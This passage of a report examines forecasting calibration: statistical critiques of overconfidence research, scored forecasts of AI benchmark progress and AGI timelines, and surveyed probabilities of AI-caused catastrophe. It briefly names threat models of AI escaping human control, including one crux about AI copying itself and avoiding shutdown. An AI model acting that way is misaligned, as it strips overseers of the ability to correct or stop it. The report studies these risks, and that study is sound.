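*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) used this idea to reconcile research that had found people too timid with research that had found them too sure. The two groups of researchers had sorted their data in opposite ways. Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* went further and proved that almost every judge will show the hard–easy effect across a series of tests, even one who is perfectly calibrated on each question. Someone who has a 75% chance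 on every question and always says 75% will look ten points overconfident on a 20-question test where luck brings 13 right answers, and ten points underconfident on one where it brings 17. Merkle calculated that in a typical experiment the effect could vanish only if random error in people's stated confidence had a variance of at least 0.167. Estimates from real data run from about 0.015 to 0.03, so the effect can't be used to distinguish good judges from bad ones.

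Choosing the questions badly can create overconfidence even without random error. People might judge which of two countries has more people by picking the one they have heard more about. That usually works, but it may fail for Finland and Zambia, and quiz writers like questions with surprising answers. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) collects results from 130 separate groups of people who had answered two-option general-knowledge questions. In 35 of them, the original researchers had drawn the questions at random from a defined set, such as all German cities above a certain size. In the other 95, they had chosen the questions some other way or hadn't explained how.

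| | Chosen questions | Randomly drawn questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Share correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

People were equally confident on chosen and randomly drawn questions, but nearly all the overconfidence came with the chosen ones. Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin had already objected to earlier results of this kind, arguing that randomly drawn questions are easier. So Juslin and colleagues compared sets of equal difficulty, with 65% right answers in both. Overconfidence was then 10 points for the chosen questions and 5 for the random ones. By their own estimate of random error, roughly half of those 5 points would arise because people can't give a confidence below 50% or above 100%. After they corrected for two statistical artefacts, most of the hard–easy effect in their own laboratory's data also disappeared, though the margin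 of error on what was left was wide.

The replies have some force. Harvey (1997) pointed out that some overconfidence remains after researchers correct how they select questions. He also argued that people who explain overconfidence as a regression effect use the word to mean something other than what psychologists had set out to explain. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) criticized Erev and colleagues' paper in the journal that had published it. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, separated three kinds of overconfidence: overrating one's own performance, overrating oneself compared with others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are exactly right. The third, which makes people's ranges too narrow, proved more persistent than the other two. Juslin and colleagues' review doesn't cover it, because they included only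 two-option questions. They also excluded questions on which the participants had professional experience.

How far the objection applies to the five professions depends on where the questions came from. It gives good reason to discount the American internists' overconfidence on cases that researchers had picked for their difficulty. It also weakens laboratory results for the public. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that 80 to 90% of people in representative national samples were overconfident on general knowledge, but a representative sample of people doesn't make the questions representative. The objection has much less force against the Chicago hospice study, which took every patient the programmes admitted in a set period, or against results for bridge players who judged contracts from their own tournaments. Random slips can't easily explain those results either. They flatten a calibration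 curve, but they left the average right in the invented example, whereas the Chicago doctors' average was far too optimistic.

### Which conditions survive

The best-supported condition is that people judge many similar cases, state numerical probabilities, learn clear outcomes and get a summary comparing their probabilities with those outcomes. The evidence comes from experiments and from the St. Louis office, where forecasters did well on the question the Weather Service checked and badly on the one it didn't. Prompt outcomes alone are not enough, since amateur bridge and chess players had them for years and were still poorly calibrated. Stating numbers alone is not enough either, as NASA's managers showed with their estimate of 1 in 100,000. But numbers are necessary for correcting a steady bias, because nobody can produce the summary without them.

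No experiment in this report shows that paying people more makes them better calibrated. The unequal-penalty formula shows how a job that punishes one kind of error more than the other can lead a judge who believes a probability is 5% to report 34%. Removing a judge's reasons to misstate a probability probably matters more than rewarding accuracy.

Using baselines improves calibration. The tournament training, which taught volunteers to use base rates, reduced their overconfidence. But the Seattle weather forecasters hardly changed their average forecast when they saw the statistical guidance, so people who already know how often the events occur may not need a formal baseline.

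People can learn to forecast events that they influence. In bridge, a declarer's play decides many contracts, yet Keren's experts were well calibrated. They were forecasting a result that includes the play, whereas a doctor often estimates what would happen without a treatment and then gives it. The doctor can't learn from the outcome how accurate that estimate was, because the patient was treated.

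Stable conditions matter to everyone who learns from the past, even those who had good feedback. The US government's seasonal outlooks drew on decades of records and still went wrong when the climate shifted.

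## Forecasts of AI progress: what the scored record shows

People have been scoring forecasts of AI progress for about five years. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do on two hard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. AI did far better than they expected, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts. Forecasters' predictions were too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts' predictions were further off.

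### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

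| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts for the three benchmarks are less bad than they look. If they gave a 25% chance to an MMLU score at least as high as the real one, a well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised by that much one time in four. The superforecasters did worse, with two results in the top tenth of their forecast distributions.

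The Olympiad question asked for the year in which AI would first win gold, so it could be scored by mid-2025 only if AI won early. Leaving it out raises the averages to 12% and 30%. The early win was still a surprise. In 2025 no model solved the hardest Olympiad problem, but in July 2026 several AI systems got full marks.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual members beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. (The tournament also asked for the chance of human extinction, and accuracy on the resolved questions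 had no correlation with those answers.)

The participants were not cautious about technology in general, since they overestimated progress in green technology. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

### A survey that came close

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers at the end of 2024 to forecast the coming year. It got 421 responses, which Epoch AI, a research group, helped score a year later.

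| Measure at the end of 2025 | Level at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
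| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark medians were mostly close, and the misses went in both directions. But some respondents had an advantage, because OpenAI announced its o3 model halfway through the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (AI Digest, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Before the announcement, the best FrontierMath score was 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3's 24% had already exceeded the median that earlier respondents gave for the end of 2025. The accurate final median of 40% therefore depended on people who answered after the announcement.

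The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The respondents started from a figure four months out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Many wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

A median close to the truth shows that a group was not biased, but it doesn't show calibration, which needs probabilities or ranges. The survey included a few probabilities, on whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60%, 30% and 65% to three increases that all happened. This gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but three questions are too few to prove anything.

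The respondents were an unusual group, mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI found that those who expected this by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, so a year of benchmark scores gave little evidence about which group was right about the longer term.

### What experts expected of 2026

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. One of its members, the writer Benjamin Todd, published his own panel forecasts and compared them with events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, includes these cases:

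| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

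The panel also forecast the time horizon measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

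The experts gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling time of about three years. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had estimated the current doubling time at four to four and a half months. The experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, and the two medians may come from different people. But the experts seem to have accepted the latest score and then gone back to expecting slow progress. The superforecasters' date for eight hours was 2028, which implies a doubling time of a little over a year.

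### Unsolved mathematics

The largest single miss concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In a December 2024 survey that Todd describes, the median forecast among more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd reports that in September 2026 an AI seems to have solved one, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

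Nearly everyone's forecast on this question was too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI about a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve such a problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd himself gave 7% for the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters still put the chance for that year at 5% (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came much closer. At the start of 2025 he suggested that his company might be about a year and a half from a solution, and OpenAI's came about twenty months later.

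In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland describes starting with the wording of the question and the prize rules. Under those rules, a problem counts as solved only when at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the proof, so he gave 2% for 2027. Asked about a base rate, he noted that the problems had been open for about a century on average and that mathematicians had solved one of the seven. He still gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because of Hassabis's remark.

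Mayland's 2% will almost certainly count as a good forecast, because a proof from September 2026 can't satisfy the two-year rule by the end of 2027. But anyone who took it to mean that AI was unlikely to solve such a problem by 2027 would have been badly misled. The 2030 forecast could also fail on the rules, since the one earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, was not announced as meeting the conditions until seven years after its publication. The wording matters on other sites too. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035.

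### AI 2027

The best-known forecast that seemed too fast is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development during 2027 and then far surpass people. They considered this the most likely single path and 2027 the most likely year, but their median was somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events ten months after the scenario was published, and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against 85% in the scenario, and AI was speeding up research less than the scenario assumed. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Treating each of the 15 numerical predictions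 separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 were about computing power, so that one topic would make up almost half of the predictions being averaged.

Progress has since moved closer to the scenario. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 0.7 to 0.9 times the scenario's. By Todd's count, the scenario gave its largest AI company yearly revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

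Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone was speeding progress up by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. The group's August model had given this less than a 4% chance, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected the fastest progress. On this measure, the scenario that critics called hype now looks too slow, though the five-month lead is very uncertain because METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3.

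At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, was late 2029. He moved it to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August. By November 2026, Kokotajlo and all his coauthors expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if no one deliberately slowed development. In 2025 they had moved their dates later. Forecasters who have taken account of everything they know shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three large moves in the same direction within a year suggest that they had been too slow to believe the trend, although the pattern could also be chance.

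### Who came closest

Todd's October 2026 review found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever the leaders predicted for six months ahead would take six to eighteen months would have done well. Company leaders have an advantage because they see unreleased models and, like a bridge declarer, partly control what they are forecasting, since they set the budgets.

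Todd scored many forecasts before their deadlines, which exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. A forecast that AI will reach 32% by December is proven too low as soon as AI reaches 40%, but a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, as may many predictions from company leaders. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

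Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, made ten forecasts in January 2026 and reviewed them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). She had given AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks during the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. By mid-August AI had done, or probably done, three of the easier tasks: playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old, making a simple visual novel and solving the hardest Olympiad problem. It looked close to making a four-minute film, and whether it could organise a child's birthday party was unclear. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably done only one, producing a publishable mathematical result, and it was nowhere near organising a wedding.

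Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities still look well calibrated, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect four of the first five and one of the second five by the end of the year. Forecasters who underestimate the pace of progress on average can still be fairly well calibrated if they leave enough room for surprise.

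### Ranges that exclude each other

Overconfidence can sometimes be seen before anyone knows the answer. In late 2024 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and asked them to give a range for each that they were 90% sure contained the answer. One question was what share of the other entrants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025) found the ranges so narrow that at most half of the readers could be right, whatever the answer.

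Suppose ten people each give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Five say "60 to 80%" and five say "85 to 99%". The ranges don't overlap, so at least five people must be wrong. This could be bad luck on one question, since well-calibrated people can all be surprised together, but Carlini saw the same pattern throughout the survey. If at most half of the ranges on every question can be right, the group can't be right 90% of the time. Readers could have avoided error by giving wide ranges, even 0 to 100%, but some were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion.

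These readers were overconfident in both directions, so their overconfidence is separate from any shared belief that AI would be slow. Some gave an upper bound below 50% for the contest, though Carlini thinks AI had already passed 50% when he asked.

LEAP's figures allow a similar check. For any group of people forecasting a quantity,

average squared error of a member = variance of the members' guesses + (group average − truth)².

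The average squared error of a group's guesses equals the squared error of the group average plus the variance of the guesses around that average. If people are calibrated, their average squared error over many questions should match the variance of the probability distributions they state. Their stated uncertainty should therefore exceed their disagreement by the squared error of the group average. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in LEAP, uncertainty within each person and disagreement between people each made up about half of the total variation. If the two were equal, the panel would be calibrated only if its average were almost exactly right, and on the AI questions above it was often far off. The split is only approximate, but it suggests that the forecasters' ranges were too narrow.

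The three authors of the August 2026 update did leave room for one another. They gave 10%, 50% and 90% points for the arrival of an automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three ranges include every date from June 2027 to April 2030, so they can all be right, although Lifland's range is more than ten times as wide as Kokotajlo's.

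### Many questions, one trend

Most of the forecasters' misses depend on how fast large language models improve, so the long list is weaker evidence against them than it looks. Someone who misjudged that speed in 2022 would have been wrong about all of MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad.

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of the superforecasters' probabilities, about 1 in 32,000. If one fast trend would bring about all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability they gave the least likely result. For the experts, the two figures are about 1 in 500 and 8.6%.

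Partial dependence can be nearly as bad. When N questions each have a correlation of r with every other, their average error carries about as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent questions. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.7, that is 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. Ten misses would then be worth little more than one. The bridge players at one table and the seven engineers at one embankment raised the same problem.

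Agreement between forecasting methods is weaker evidence when they extrapolate the same trend. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues made three estimates of when an automated coder would arrive, based on METR's time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue. They were encouraged that the dates were similar, but all three methods extrapolated the same recent boom. Three months later, they moved their forecasts earlier.

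Separate rounds of forecasting provide better evidence than separate questions in one round. The 2025 forecasters knew how those of 2021 and 2022 had done and could have adjusted, but most still predicted slower progress than occurred. The AI Digest respondents were the main exception, and they were enthusiasts who answered just as o3 appeared.

### Has anything special gone wrong?

Alexander calls AI an anomaly, a field where forecasting techniques that work everywhere else seem to fail. He says the best AI forecasters, which now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, have also underestimated AI progress. But he adds that some experts see no problem.

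There is a reasonable case for that view. Events with a 10% chance do happen, a single trend that ran faster than expected can explain many of the surprises, and commentators pick out the surprising results. The tournament's superforecasters were as accurate as the experts over all 38 questions. If AI progress had slowed after 2022, the same people and methods would have looked wise. On this view, the right response is to widen one's ranges a little and wait for more independent evidence.

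This explanation fits a single round of forecasts much better than five years of them, because Steinhardt's contests, the 2022 tournament, the researchers' survey of December 2024 and the panel's forecasts for 2026 all missed in the same direction.

The other view is that superforecasters' habits work on the questions where they learned them but mislead on AI. In the geopolitical tournament, a good forecaster began with how often something had happened before and assumed that most things would stay as they were. Mayland reasoned similarly when he remarked that one solution in about a century was not rapid progress. His forecast for driverless taxis also allowed for regulators and factories, which slow change in the physical world but have little effect on a test score. Todd describes a similar habit in himself. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would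 last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He had also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a small step, though on a steady exponential path it is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters can trust trends too little or too much. People with good records on AI earned them by extending trends even when the results sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted chatbots that reason in written notes and then work as agents. It was mostly wrong in predicting a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *AI 2027* predicted that China would have merged its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but the laboratories still compete. Trends are a poor guide to politics,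 which may now matter more to how AI develops.

The evidence favours a mild version of the second view. In the 2022 tournament, nobody's forecasts clearly beat a rule that continued the trend, and neither did the pooled median. AI experts, who had no special attachment to geopolitical base rates, also expected progress to be too slow, so superforecasting habits can't be the whole explanation. Those habits can also change. By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected eight-hour time horizons and general AI earlier than its experts did, and since summer 2025 they had raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

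A direct test would give superforecasters and AI specialists the same questions on benchmarks, adoption and government policy, and compare both groups with two simple rules, one that extends the recent trend and one that predicts no change. If superforecasters' habits are to blame, they should do worse only on the benchmark questions. If they were unlucky once, their disadvantage should fade over several years.

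### Which conditions hold for AI timelines

The seven conditions from the five professions give very different results for short-range benchmark forecasts than for forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

| Condition | Benchmarks a year or two ahead | Date of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers part of the job | Yes, in surveys and contests | Yes, in surveys |
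| Many similar cases | Dozens, but tied to one trend | One event |
| Prompt, clear outcomes | Within months, mostly clear | None so far, and people dispute the definition |
| Judge doesn't alter outcomes | Mostly; AI companies choose what to train for and report | No; a warning may lead people to slow down |
| Rewards for accuracy | Rankings and a few prizes | Hardly any before the event |
| Stable environment | No, the trend sped up in 2024 | No |
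| Baseline or model | Trend lines, which are hard to beat | Several models, which share assumptions |

People who forecast AI benchmarks now get much better feedback than doctors get on pneumonia. They can see within months how a prediction did, and scorers publish summaries of whole sets of forecasts, which is the kind of feedback that worked best in the laboratory. This feedback may be helping, since Todd says that he had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. But LEAP's forecasts for METR's measure, made after these lessons, were nearly out of date within three weeks. When a trend keeps getting steeper, feedback on last year's forecasts is less useful for predicting this year's progress.

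For AGI there is no feedback, and even a clear question is hard to write. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. In 2026 LEAP asked when more than half of its own panel would agree that it exists. Under the definition it supplied, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The medians differ a good deal:

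| Forecasters | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | "Advanced AI" exists | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Digest respondents, 2024–25 | The same | 2030 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The first figure comes from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* and the second from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers and the AI Digest respondents used the same definition but gave dates 17 years apart. LEAP's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the experts thought 80% likely. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves their median from 2050 to about 2057.

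The researchers' median date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. It is unclear whether they had learned something. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that they were following an old tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. Their 2023 date was 24 years away, and so was the date that LEAP's experts, a different group using a different definition, gave in 2026.

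Intermediate milestones should provide some feedback, but many are hard to score. *AI 2027* forecasts that in 2027 there will be an AI that a company would prefer to all of its human researchers, but no company is likely to run that test. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The forecasters are now urging companies and governments to slow it, and if that happens, no one will be able to say whether 2027 was right. Survey scenarios can be hard to score for other reasons. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes every software engineer and develops cures for cancer. A reader objected that this summary misreported the answers. Even if the summary were accurate, someone would have to decide how to score the forecast if AI outdid the engineers but didn't write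 the novels.

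## Estimates of AI catastrophe: which conditions are missing

Forecasts of AGI are hard to score, but people will be around to try. If AI wipes out humanity, nobody will be left to check which forecasts were right. People still give probabilities for that outcome, and in one survey of AI researchers the answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

### What researchers asked and what people answered

The most careful attempt to collect such numbers was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the source of some of the benchmark forecasts in the previous section. It asked about two events. In a catastrophe, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In an extinction, AI kills everyone or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts:

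| Event caused by AI | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Later accounts sometimes blur the distinctions between these figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI as roughly 3%, but that is the median for the AI experts alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the headline figures of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters cover extinction from every cause.

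The AI experts were also a small and unusual group. The 95% confidence interval around their 3% runs from 0.49% to 10%. About 42% of the tournament's experts on all subjects, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a leading threat. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

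Surveys reach far more people but ask each of them much less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, 15% of those invited. Each received one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
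|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the question about it should have drawn lower answers than the general question, but it drew slightly higher ones. The doubled median exaggerates the difference, because people like round numbers and a small shift can move the middle answer from 5% to 10%. The gap between 47% and 51% could be chance. But even equal answers would be a mistake unless the researchers thought loss of control was the only danger. The St. Louis weather forecasters made a similar mistake when they sometimes gave a whole city a lower chance of rain than one gauge inside it.

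The form of the answer can matter much more than this. The survey's paper describes a test in which American college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. People who saw example odds for rare events gave much lower estimates. The effect is probably smaller for AI researchers and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, but nobody knows by how much.

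Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. Possible explanations for the difference include an audience that chose to attend, the added condition that AI development continued "unimpeded", the use of bands instead of free answers, and two more years of AI progress.

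The survey of researchers is less open to the objection that worried people were more likely to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead points out that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so enthusiasts did not produce the number. But it is a little worrying that people who had barely considered the subject gave the same figure as everyone else. Some AI researchers may have meant only "unlikely", as may the Istanbul doctors who put the chance of a very rare cancer at 5%.

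Two collections of estimates from 2026 are less alarming than they look. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carry on as usual. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity. If the 18 risks were independent, the answers would imply at least an 85% chance of one or more such disasters by late 2030. The risks overlap, which lowers the figure, but it can't be below the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. This is therefore one of the few estimates that people will be able to check soon, at least for deaths and financial losses. Harms such as damage to democracy will be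 harder to agree on.

The other collection of estimates comes from Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which put the researchers' general question to 241 language models in November. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models' agreement is not evidence of accuracy. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks the models largely echo what people have written. Counting them as 241 independent estimates would repeat the mistake of treating four bridge players at one table as four separate contracts.

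Prominent individuals have also given estimates, several of which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites in support of the treaty it proposes. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, spoke in 2023 of a 20% chance that AI turns out catastrophic. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have warned of a threat to humanity's existence, but the paper quotes no probability from either.

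### Months of argument

If the gap between the tournament's groups came from missing information, discussion should have narrowed it. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group's forecasts changed materially over the four months.

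Some participants blamed the format. One recalled a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and another wanted calls instead of written comments. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to find out what was driving the disagreement. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical spent eight weeks on background reading, online debate and video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

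The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of "embarrassing accuracy feedback." They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The overestimate is an error, but the pattern of forecasts is weaker evidence of this bias, because someone who sincerely thinks that the danger begins with much more powerful AI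 would forecast the same way.

### Why short-run accuracy didn't settle it

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether it would help to trust the forecasters who had been most accurate so far. It sorted the participants into quarters by their accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

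Given this result, neither sceptics nor people worried about AI can make the popular argument that the better forecasters in this tournament tended to share their view. The test was too weak to show whether forecasting skill helps people judge long-run risk.

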